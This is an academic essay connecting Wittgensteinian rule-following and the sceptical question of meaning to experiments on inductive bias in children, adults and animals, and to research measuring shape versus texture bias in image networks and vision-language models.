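John McDowell and Barry Stroud think the sceptic's form of the constitutive question rests on a mistake. McDowell traces the mistake to the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can sort right answers from wrong ones, an assumption Wittgenstein rejects in §201. Stroud says the sceptic asks for facts that someone could recognise without yet having a language, and for rules that tell her what it is correct to say given those facts. Nothing could meet this demand, and people who already speak a language don't need it met. If we ask McDowell or Stroud what makes 1002 right, they can say that the order was to add 2. *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game* (2024) defends a reading of this kind. It accepts that every account of following a rule will be circular and does not treat this as a flaw.

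Many philosophers find it unsatisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can ask how there come to be standards of correctness at all without asking for something that would get a speaker into language from outside. Boghossian worries more specifically about a regress. To follow a rule, it seems, a person must infer what it requires in the case at hand, but inferring is itself rule-following, so it would need a further inference, and so on without end. Miller replies that people can accept a rule and apply it without any inference in between, because others have trained them in a practice. For Miller, the words "training" and "practice" already involve meaning. *Wittgenstein and the possibility of meaning* (Miller 2024) develops this into the view that someone who understands a word intends to exercise her ability to use it.

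This still doesn't explain why the training works on children and not on cats. *Bring Me an Apple!* (2025), an article on learning in Wittgenstein, argues that training cannot fully account for how people learn practices, because our nature as individuals and as a species also shapes what we learn. Shared human nature can therefore play a large role in making the practice possible without making any particular answer right. If all children became unteachable, soon nobody would be able to add, but it would be odd to conclude that 1002 had been the wrong answer.

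On this view, the steady network's answers accord with the rule, but they don't show whether it follows the rule. That depends on whether engineers have trained it in a practice, in Miller's full sense, or have only adjusted its weights. The straying network's 5s are wrong answers to the question we asked, as is the pupil's 1004.

### Ginsborg's child and parrot

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, looks for a position between dispositionalism and a refusal to explain meaning. Dispositions alone don't account for the "ought" in meaning. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but when it fails to dissolve in a saturated solution, it isn't doing anything it ought not to do. But if meaning is a unique kind of state that we can't explain, it is hard to see why it should affect what a person says.

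Ginsborg imagines a child who learns to count by twos the way children learn to count by ones, by listening and joining in. After 40 the child says 42. She can't state any rule, and she may not know what 40 plus 2 is. But if someone suggests that she should have said 43, she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg uses the term "primitive normativity" for the child's sense that 42 fits what came before, which doesn't depend on her first recognising a rule that it obeys.

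A parrot might learn to say "green" from samples that are all green, opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will then say "green" for a translucent green cup or a green apple. Its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün", but only an innate tendency explains why it goes by colour rather than opacity or inedibility. Ginsborg thinks the child likewise says 42 because it is natural for human beings to go on that way. Unlike the parrot, the child also takes 42 to be appropriate. Since this attitude doesn't lead her to say 42, someone who wanted only to predict her answers could ignore it.

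In Ginsborg's account, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give sums and to take each answer, as one gives it, to fit one's earlier answers. This allows for mistakes. If I forget to carry and say that 68 + 57 is 115, I have failed to give the answer I was disposed to regard as appropriate. The account also implies, surprisingly, that when someone who unknowingly means quus by "+" says that 68 + 57 is 5, her answer is correct in her idiolect but is not what she ought to say after her earlier sums.

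Ginsborg denies that a child who says 43, and is just as sure that it fits, is in the same position as the child who says 42. She thinks our conviction that 42 fits outweighs the theoretical thought that both answers are equally good, even though no neutral principle could settle the matter. She wouldn't make an exception even for a prodigy who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The full sequence lists the numbers on either side of each Mersenne prime (a prime one less than a power of two), and the tester may conclude that the child is a genius. But the prodigy owes the tester an explanation, and a child who says 10 does not. Here our shared reaction does help to decide what a learner ought to say, though Ginsborg wouldn't settle the matter by counting how many people agree.

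Verheggen and other critics object that a pattern of answers still fits more than one meaning, even if the speaker takes each answer to be appropriate. If Ginsborg appeals to the speaker's dispositions to choose between those meanings, she faces the same difficulties as dispositionalism. Miller objects on similar grounds in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019), calling her answer to the problem of very large numbers inadequate. He also thinks she is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding guides her use of a word. The objection about large numbers seems right to me in one respect that matters for machines, since nobody has any attitude to sums too long to read. It weakens the contrast between the child and the parrot much less.

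On Ginsborg's account, the steady network is like a parrot unless it takes its answers to fit the earlier ones, and a record of correct sums can't show that it does. If the straying network had this attitude, it would mean something like quus, and its 5s would be correct in its own idiolect, but they still wouldn't be what it ought to say given the earlier sums.

### Uniformity, whoever is learning

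David Lewis, an American philosopher, places part of the standard of correctness outside speakers and communities. In 1983 he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them are really alike. Unit charge is perfectly natural. Addition is not, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it is defined by one rule for small numbers *or* another for large ones. When a speaker's use fits both, addition is the more eligible meaning. Green is more eligible than grue for the same reason.

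Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and arithmetical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that speakers know what they mean by "+" without inferring it from facts about naturalness, and that Lewis's account seems to leave them no part in choosing that meaning.

James Shaw gives the sceptic a similar answer without Lewis's metaphysics. *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal and several objections. Jones has done sums with small numbers in good conditions. Addition continues those sums in the most regular and uniform way, while quaddition starts to do something different at 57. Shaw thinks this is part of what it is for Jones to mean addition. He uses "uniform" in its everyday sense, and complains that Lewis's naturalness plays no part in how people ordinarily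 decide what someone means. He does not expect his answer to persuade the deviant pupil, because he thinks nothing could justify our continuation to someone like that.

In the symposium, Ginsborg replies that the sceptic was attacking my confidence that I should say 125. The sceptic can grant that addition is the most uniform continuation and still ask how I know that I didn't intend the most "quuniform" one. Shaw regards this as a question about justification, which he has set aside. Miller raises a different problem. People can usually say what they mean without working it out from evidence, yet what they do later can show that they were wrong. If judgments about uniformity have the same puzzling combination of features, Shaw has only moved the problem. If they don't, it is unclear what they have to do with meaning as we ordinarily understand it. Shaw rejects demands of this sort.

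Oskari Kuusela's objection is more fundamental. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark in §225 that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven, and concludes that sameness can't be a standard independent of the rule. The deviant pupil also says that he went on in the same way. If "uniform" only means uniform to humans, Shaw's standard depends on our shared reactions after all. If it means more, Shaw needs a measure of uniformity independent of our reactions, which brings him much closer to Lewis than he wants to be. Such a measure is hard to find, since even simplicity varies with the language of description.

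If Lewis or Shaw is right, however, sharing human reactions matters less than tracking real uniformities. The answer 1004 would be wrong even if every pupil in the world wrote it. A network with strange biases could mean addition, as long as it continued in the uniform way. And a network that matched people so closely that it copied their carrying errors would do worse than one that carried correctly. The network that strays into answering 5 is harder to judge. If we count only its small sums, addition is their most uniform continuation, so the 5s are mistakes. If we also count a million 5s as part of its use, addition no longer fits. Shaw would count only the clearly good applications, but for an unfamiliar machine it may not be clear which those are.

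### What experiments on bias can contribute

In an experiment on inductive bias, researchers give people and networks the same examples, then test them on a case where the rules that fit those examples give different answers, and count the responses. Whatever makes an answer correct, the counts are direct evidence of how each kind of learner tends to generalize, at least in cases like those tested.

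Dispositionalists can also use the results on the constitutive question, because they think meaning consists in dispositions and the answers are samples of those dispositions. Kripke's Wittgenstein can use them too, since on his view a learner's agreement with us entitles us to say that the learner means addition. On Ginsborg's view, the disposition and the sense that an answer fits both matter, and the experiments cover only the disposition. Pettit would learn more from an experiment in which people and the network could correct one another.

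Experiments bear less directly on the views of Lewis and Shaw. An experiment can supply the record of use that a uniform rule has to continue, and it can show whether a network follows that rule, but counting answers can't show which continuation is the uniform one. McDowell and Stroud could learn from the results that some kinds of learner are very hard to train, but they would not expect the results to explain why 1002 comes after 1000.

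## How far do human beings share their reactions?

Wittgenstein's account depends on people reacting to teaching in much the same way, but he did not investigate how far they do. Psychologists have since tested this on small tasks, such as naming a toy or continuing a graph. In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) gave a reason to expect at least some agreement.

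Quine argues that no creature can form a habit unless some things already strike it as more alike than others. In his example, quoted in the article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The animal was rewarded only for the circle, so the reward can't have taught it that ellipses are closer to circles than triangles are. Without a prior spacing of qualities, Quine writes, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". He concludes that a standard of similarity is in some sense innate. His argument shows that every learner must start with some spacing, as the no-free-lunch theorems also imply, but it doesn't show that all human beings start with the same one.

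Quine uses natural selection to explain why our spacing works. In a line that Sankey (2021) quotes in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, Quine says that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they reproduce. Common descent would also explain why people share a spacing. Quine knew that this was circular, because the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but he thought philosophy had no firmer starting point than science. Sankey takes the circularity more seriously. He replies that induction is reliable because the world contains kinds whose members share essential properties, and that this would be true however we argued for it.

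Even if we accept Quine's circular argument, selection can only have favoured distinctions that affected survival and reproduction. An animal that expected grass to turn blue might have gone hungry, but writing 1004 after 1000 would have made no difference to our ancestors' survival. Our way of continuing number series must therefore come from teaching or be a by-product of something else. Quine also thought that a person's sense of similarity changes with age, and that scientific standards gradually take over from it. In a comment below the Quine passage on Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), the blogger suggests that we inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves.

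### Naming a new object

A child who hears an adult call a wooden toy a "dax" has only that example to show whether the word applies to things of that shape, to wooden things or to anything of that size. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed 2- and 3-year-olds a roughly U-shaped wooden object and told them it was a dax. They then brought out seven other toys, according to Scientific American. Some had the shape of the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. The researcher held up each toy and asked "Is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax.

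By about age two, children who learn a name for an object extend it to objects of the same shape rather than the same material or size, according to Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues' review of thirty years of research, *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It is much weaker when researchers give no name and just ask which things go together, so it doesn't depend only on which objects look most alike to a child.

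Adults make similar judgments about names. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave objects invented names and showed 30 adults a picture of each object paired with an altered version. The adults rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. Ratings fell fastest when the researchers added or removed parts, and next fastest when they deformed the shape. By the tenth of up to twenty rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average rating was below 3, which meant the adults tended to reject the name. They were stricter about invented objects than about familiar ones, such as a chair with a new name, and by the last round the ratings differed by two points. Tür and colleagues connect this with the theory that people believe familiar kinds have a hidden nature that stays the same when their appearance changes.

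Before a child can extend a name by shape, she has to take it as a name for the object. Quine raised a puzzle about this in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, a part of a rabbit, or a stage in its life. Children usually take a new word to name the whole object, which psychologists call the whole-object bias. They also tend to assume that each object has only one name, which is called the mutual exclusivity bias. A child who knows the word "banana" but has no word for a whisk will probably hand over the whisk if she sees both and someone asks for the "dax".

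The two biases can conflict. If an adult points at a fish and says "dorsal fin", a child who already knows the word "fish" can't take the new phrase as a second name for the whole animal without giving up mutual exclusivity. Ellen Markman and Gwyneth Wachtel (1988) found that children who already knew a name for an object tended to apply a new term to one of its parts, while children who didn't tended to apply it to the whole object. So two children with the same biases can interpret the same lesson differently if they know different words.

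The bias towards shape is reliable on average but far from universal. Abdelrahim and Frank (2024), in *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, statistically combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. The full version includes 435 results for solid objects, and the average preference for shape is 0.60 standard deviations above no preference. If children's scores followed a bell curve, about 73 in 100 would lean towards shape, which is far less agreement than in an arithmetic class, where nearly everyone agrees. The true figure may be lower, because small studies report suspiciously large effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

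### Six ways to divide eight figures

In naming experiments, researchers give the child one example and see what she does next. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) instead taught people whole categories and measured how hard each was to learn. They used sets of eight items that differed in three features, each with two possible values. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, illustrate the design with figures that are square or triangular, black or white, and large or small.

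There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight figures as one category and the other four as the second. Many of these are the same problem with the features exchanged. For example, dividing squares from triangles has the same structure as dividing black figures from white ones. If we count such problems as one, only six types remain. The table gives an example of each, with the average number of trials learners needed in Nosofsky and colleagues' repetition of the experiment.

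| Type | Which figures belong | Feature words in the rule | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | square | 1 | 44 |
| II | black and square, or white and triangular | 4 | 85 |
| III | small and black, or large and square | 4 | 122 |
| IV | square and (large or black), or large and black | 5 | 127 |
| V | square and (large or black), or small and white and triangular | 6 | 134 |
| VI | square and (large and black, or small and white), or triangular and (large and white, or small and black) | 10 | nearly 200 |

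In these examples, Types III, IV and V differ by only one figure, although their rules look very different. Each category contains every square except the small white one, plus one triangle, which is small and black in Type III, large and black in Type IV, and small and white in Type V.

Shepard and his colleagues had tested only six people. Nosofsky and colleagues tested 120 students at Indiana University on two types each, so each type had 40 learners. A student saw a figure, chose a category and learned whether the choice was right. This continued until the student went through the eight figures four times in a row without an error, or reached 400 trials. The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961. Type I was easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V with no significant difference between them, and Type VI was hardest.

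Feldman (2000) proposed that a category is harder to learn when the shortest rule defining it is longer. He measured a rule's length by counting the feature words in a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", and called the length of the shortest formula the category's Boolean complexity. In his experiments, which Chater (2000) discusses in *The logic of human learning*, people learned to pick out a "species" of amoeba from pictures in which features such as the shape and size of the nucleus varied. Feldman tested 41 types of category, grouped into six families by their number of features and members. Within every family, accuracy fell as complexity rose. Complexity accounted for 37 to 98 per cent of the variation, although two of the families contain only three types each, and a close fit to three points is easy to get.

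The measure fits the original six types less well than it first seemed to. Finding the shortest formula is often very hard, so Feldman used approximate methods, which gave Types III, IV and V six feature words each. But the table has a rule for Type III with only four, the same number as for Type II, and students needed about 36 more trials to learn Type III than Type II. Shepard's explanation was that a learner can ignore size in Type II but has to attend to all three features in Type III. In later experiments with features that people can't easily attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, Type II lost its advantage. Vigo has proposed a rival measure based on invariance, roughly how far a category stays the same when one feature changes, and it also predicts the order of the six types.

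These averages show that students mostly agree about which categories are easy, even though psychologists disagree about what makes them easy. The averages don't directly show how people generalize, because the students saw all eight figures with the right answers. It seems likely that someone who finds a Type I rule easiest will also guess it when the examples leave a choice, as in the problem of the three lamps, but that is an inference from these results.

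### Continuing a function

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) studied how people generalize from one quantity to another. A person saw one bar and set a second bar to the length that seemed to go with it. The first person in each chain learned from pairs of lengths that the experimenters had chosen. These pairs followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or had no pattern. The next person learned from the first person's test answers, and so on through nine people. Most chains ended with a rising straight line, whatever pairs they had started with, and a few ended with a falling line.

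The experimenters used chains because a chain can reveal a bias that is hard to see in one learner. Suppose that, before seeing any data, learners think a straight line is nine times as likely as a curve, and that half of all lessons show clearly which it is while the other half fit both equally well. If the first lesson comes from a curve, the first learner settles on a curve with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. For the second learner the probability is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.325, and by the ninth it has fallen to about 0.10, the probability learners gave a curve before any lesson. This result depends on learners choosing between hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If people always chose the more likely one, the chain would exaggerate their bias.

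People expect straight lines by default, but they can learn a U-shaped curve if someone keeps correcting them. This default may explain why nearly everyone expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, and why the deviant pupil's series is so surprising, since its graph is a straight line that becomes steeper at 1000.

### Following a pointing hand

Researchers usually test the reaction to pointing, which Wittgenstein used as an example, by hiding food or a toy under one of two containers and pointing at the right one. Guessing would succeed half the time. Tanya Behne, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (2005) found that infants did better than chance from 14 months. Brian Hare and colleagues (2002) found that dogs also used pointing and similar cues, even as puppies, while chimpanzees did much worse.

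Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than dogs are, so whether a species shares our reaction to pointing doesn't depend simply on how closely it is related to us. Critics of the comparison object that infants usually sat near the person who pointed, while apes often watched through bars, and that apes brought up among people do considerably better. This evidence shows that upbringing matters, but it doesn't make descent a good guide to which animals will respond as we do.

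A dog that follows a pointing finger may still generalize differently from a child. Emile van der Zee, Helen Zulch and Daniel Mills (2012) taught new words to a border collie called Gable and then tested which other objects he would fetch for them. After a short time with a word he chose objects by size, and after a longer time by texture, but shape made little difference. Gable was only one dog, but his trainers could have watched him fetch the right toy for weeks without discovering that they and he would extend its name to different things.

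### Where people differ

Children usually extend the name of a solid object to things of the same shape, but they often extend the name of something like a paste or a powder to things of the same material. Kucker and colleagues report that the wording matters too, since English-speaking children look for the same shape after hearing "a dax" but may look for the same material after hearing "some dax" if the thing isn't solid.

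Japanese doesn't mark the difference between "a" and "some" in this way, but it has different verbs for the presence of animate and inanimate things. Hanako Yoshida and Linda Smith showed children objects with four short pipe cleaners attached, which could be taken for limbs. Japanese-speaking children who heard the verb for animate things extended an object's name only to others that matched it in both shape and texture, as if the objects were animals. English-speaking children extended it to anything of the same shape. Kaveri Subrahmanyam and Hsin-Hua Chen (2006) found that English and Mandarin speakers differed more with age. Three-year-olds in both groups went by shape, but Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults went by material, while English speakers still preferred shape.

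It is hard to tell how general these differences are. In the full version of Abdelrahim and Frank's meta-analysis, 405 of 486 results came from English. Speakers of non-Indo-European languages showed a weaker preference for shape, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the group included languages as different as Japanese and Tsimane', which is spoken in the Bolivian lowlands. The studies' methods varied so much that the analysis can't rule out large cultural differences either.

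Studies of how adults sort things conflict more clearly. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues (2002) showed people a drawing, for example of a flower, and two groups of other flowers. Every flower in one group shared a single feature with the drawing, such as the stem, and the flowers in the other group resembled it more closely overall. When asked which group the drawing was more similar to, most European Americans chose by the single feature, and most East Asians by overall resemblance. But Gregory Murphy, David Bosch and ShinWoo Kim (2017) ran the task with Americans in five experiments and found a consistent preference for overall resemblance. The difference between cultures may depend on details of the task, or may not exist. Either way, people in one country can evidently sort the same few drawings by different principles.

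### Inborn, learned or taught?

Evidence from infants suggests that people are sensitive to shape early and without being taught. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, let infants watch one object go behind a screen and another come out. At four and a half months they used a difference in shape or size to work out that there were two objects. They didn't use pattern until seven and a half months, or colour until eleven and a half. This shows that shape matters to infants before they have words, but it doesn't show that they expect things with the same name to have the same shape.

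That expectation seems to grow with vocabulary. Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each could say fewer than 25 nouns. As the children learned more nouns, they paid more attention to shape in the naming task, according to the abstract in Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns*. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) mention one explanation in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, which is that children form an "overhypothesis". A child who has learned that balls have one shape, cups another and spoons another concludes that the next noun will probably also name things that are alike in shape.

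Larissa Samuelson (2002) tested this directly by teaching 17-month-olds names for objects in well-defined shape categories over seven weeks. The children began to extend other new names by shape earlier than untrained children did, and they learned more nouns at home. Similar training has also led infants to extend names by what an object does. So teaching can change the bias, although some biases may be easier to teach than others. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven. When the examples also differed in irrelevant ways and the researchers labelled all of them, the children scored 90 per cent on categories defined by shape but only 48 per cent on those defined by size, no better than guessing.

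Abdelrahim and Frank compared early vocabularies in 2024 and found only limited variation in children's first nouns across languages. We would expect more variation if differences in vocabulary caused the differences between cultures. The cultural differences that vocabulary doesn't explain may come from grammar, the objects around a child or the design of the experiments.

If a reaction is inborn, a learner without our ancestry will lack it unless its makers happen to build in something similar. If people learn it from regularities in their surroundings, another kind of learner could acquire it from similar experience, but might acquire a different one from different examples. If it depends on teaching, the learner must also respond to teachers as children do. The shape bias probably involves all three, so neither a shared origin nor shared examples alone would guarantee it.

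People also don't have to rely on their first reactions. Most of the naming experiments leave out correction to see what a child does without it, but in ordinary life a child who calls a horse "dog" is soon corrected. The students who learned the six types of category received corrections, and they reached the standard on 234 of 240 problems. Even for Type VI, which almost nobody would guess, 36 of 40 students ended up dividing the figures as the experimenters did. But there were only eight figures, and the students received corrections on every one. No teacher could correct every use of a word or every step of a number series.

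## Do networks go by shape, as people do, or by texture?

Almost every photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A network that learns to label photographs can go by either cue or a mixture of the two, and the training examples hardly distinguish between these options. As with Gable the border collie, the network's right answers don't show which cue it uses. To find out, an experimenter needs a picture with the outline of one kind of thing and the surface of another. The network's label for such a picture can reveal which cue it goes by, just as continuing the series past 1000 revealed how the deviant pupil had understood the rule.

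### A cat with an elephant's skin

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures of this kind, called cue-conflict images. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. An animal's texture was usually a patch of its skin or fur, and a bottle's was a picture crowded with bottles. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks they tested labelled correctly.

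A style-transfer program then combined a photograph of an object with a texture. The program adjusts a picture's pixels to match the visual features at each place in the photograph, which preserves the object's outline. It also adjusts them to match which features tend to occur together in the texture, regardless of where they are. One result was a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, so the researchers converted answers like "tabby cat" into "cat". A shape answer names the category of the outline, a texture answer names the category of the surface, and all other answers drop out. The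 score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

For example, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a network that gave the shape category for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture category for 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent. The other 40 per cent of the images, which it put in neither category, did not count towards the score.

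In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks were all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters to every part of an image. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22.1 per cent, and VGG-16 scored 17.2 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cat with elephant skin, its top three predictions were Indian elephant, indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

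### Why the early networks went by texture

A network can label most ImageNet photographs without using outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested one that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together. Its top five labels included the right one for 70 per cent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for a full ResNet-50.

They then restyled the whole of ImageNet, giving each photograph the surface of a randomly chosen painting but keeping its label, so that the surface no longer indicated the category. Trained and tested on these pictures, the small-patch network scored only 10 per cent, while ResNet-50 scored 79. Training on these pictures, with no change to the network's design, also gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 81 per cent on the cue-conflict images.

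Hermann and colleagues looked to ordinary training for the cause of networks' preference for texture. They first trained new networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, some to name the shape and others to name the texture. One set of pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to go by shape at least as easily as by texture, so nothing in their design prevented them from using shape.

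The way training images are cropped turned out to matter more. Developers usually train image networks on random crops of photographs, some showing as little as 8 per cent of the original. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Combining larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

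They concluded that people and networks may differ here mainly because of the data they see. This seems right but incomplete. A network trained on thousands of close-ups of fur labelled "cat" has to identify the animal by its fur because the outline isn't visible, and children get few examples like that. But every design they trained in the ordinary way still went by texture most of the time, so none of these designs produced the human preference for shape by itself.

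### How the score rose

By 2023 some networks had reached the human range. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, classified pictures with programs built to generate images from text. They added random noise to a test picture and had Google's Imagen remove it once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a cat" and "A bad photo of a clock". The answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the test picture. Imagen's shape bias was 99 per cent, and two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, scored 93 and 92. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99. The best earlier network, the very large ViT-22B, had scored 87.

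Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to remove noise makes a network rely more on the overall structure of a picture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Imagen received pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture that far blurs away much of its texture. They blurred the test images for a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, and its shape bias rose from 60 per cent as the blur increased. They concluded that blur alone could account for Imagen's result. It is less obvious that this explains the results of the other two generators, which received larger pictures.

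Blurring the picture is arguably fair, because the human eye also loses fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. But CLIP's weights did not change, so a network can apparently shift from texture towards shape without learning anything, because the blurred picture has less texture left.

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a text and reply in words, rely on shape more than the early networks did but less than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked a range of these models which of 16 options best described each cue-conflict image. Their shape bias ran from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. Most scored higher than the version of CLIP that many of them use to process images, which scored about 60 per cent.

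The wording of the question also affected shape bias. By searching for effective prompts, Gavrikov and colleagues varied the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 per cent, with little change in how many images it got right by either cue. People's shape bias fell from 96 per cent to about 70 when experimenters told them to name the texture and ignore the shape. Even then, they went by shape about as often as the most shape-biased of these models did without such an instruction.

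CLIP's results also depend on how its prompts word the category names, so a figure for CLIP means little without the prompts. Jaini and colleagues report a shape bias of 57 per cent when CLIP combines 80 phrasings of each category name, and 80 per cent when it uses only one. But with the single phrasing, its accuracy on a large set of distorted pictures fell from 71 to 55 per cent.

A newborn sees a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and its vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) filtered ordinary training photographs to imitate this development from birth to the age of 25, so that the network received the poorest images first. The version they tuned for shape scored 94 per cent after training on a small collection and 90 per cent after training on a larger one, compared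 with 32 and 34 per cent for ordinary training. Children aged four to six average 88 per cent on the same test.

Most earlier work of this kind had used blur alone. A balanced version of the new training scored 85 per cent with all three changes, 73 per cent with only the gradual improvement in contrast, and 41 per cent with only the improvement in sharpness. Presenting the same range of images in a random order of "ages" gave a weaker shape bias than presenting them in sequence. The filters are only a rough model of infant vision, and infants don't learn from a million labelled photographs. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a convolutional network needs a human brain or body to prefer outlines.

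| Observer or network | Shape bias (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, restyled photographs | 81 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, larger crops, blur, noise and altered colours | 62 | Hermann and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87 | Jaini and colleagues |
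| Parti, Stable Diffusion, Imagen | 92, 93, 99 | Jaini and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, neutral question | 53–74 | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, infant-to-adult sequence, tuned for shape | 90–94 | Lu and colleagues |

### Does the score measure a preference?

All of these figures rely on the cue-conflict images, and several researchers doubt that the images work as intended. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) find three faults. The textures contain pieces of outline, so a boat with a "chair" surface has bits of chair in it. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up much more of the picture. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

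They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in an artificial picture but depend on the other to recognise ordinary photographs. In their own experiment, they therefore weakened one cue at a time. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A smoothing filter reduces texture but keeps most edges. Twenty people and a dozen networks labelled 800 photographs, and this time the people chose from written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

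| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture, but only 28 per cent when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape, like the form of an ear or a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training removed much of the difference between networks and people, and CLIP came very close to people.

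The title of their paper is stronger than this evidence. When they checked the smoothing filter at almost the same setting, about half of the measured texture remained. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when half of the texture is removed may depend on texture a good deal, and people lost only 2 per cent. The shuffling result is harder to explain away, because shuffling leaves the texture intact and a network that needed only texture should have done well. But shuffling also fills the picture with false edges that no training photograph contained, as the researchers acknowledge, and these may have caused some of the errors. Both experiments may well be right, since ResNet-50 could need ears and wheels to label ordinary photographs and still answer "elephant" when elephant skin covers the entire picture.

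Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the outlines or the textures in a sample of cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants scored 0.73 for outlines and 0.29 for textures. So when people answered by shape 96 per cent of the time, they may often have done so because they couldn't recognise the texture. If networks could identify textures that people couldn't, that is a real difference in what the two can detect, but not in what they prefer.

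Another problem is that shape bias, being a ratio, can rise because a network has got worse. A network that gives the shape category for 8 per cent of the images and the texture category for 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent. So does a network that gives them for 80 and 20 per cent, though it is far better at recognising both. When Kim and colleagues rounded the weights of several ResNets more and more coarsely, accuracy fell steadily and shape bias rose. The networks of Hermann and colleagues did get better at identifying shapes. The one that reached a shape bias of 62.2 per cent gave the shape category for 38.3 per cent of all the images, over three times as many as before.

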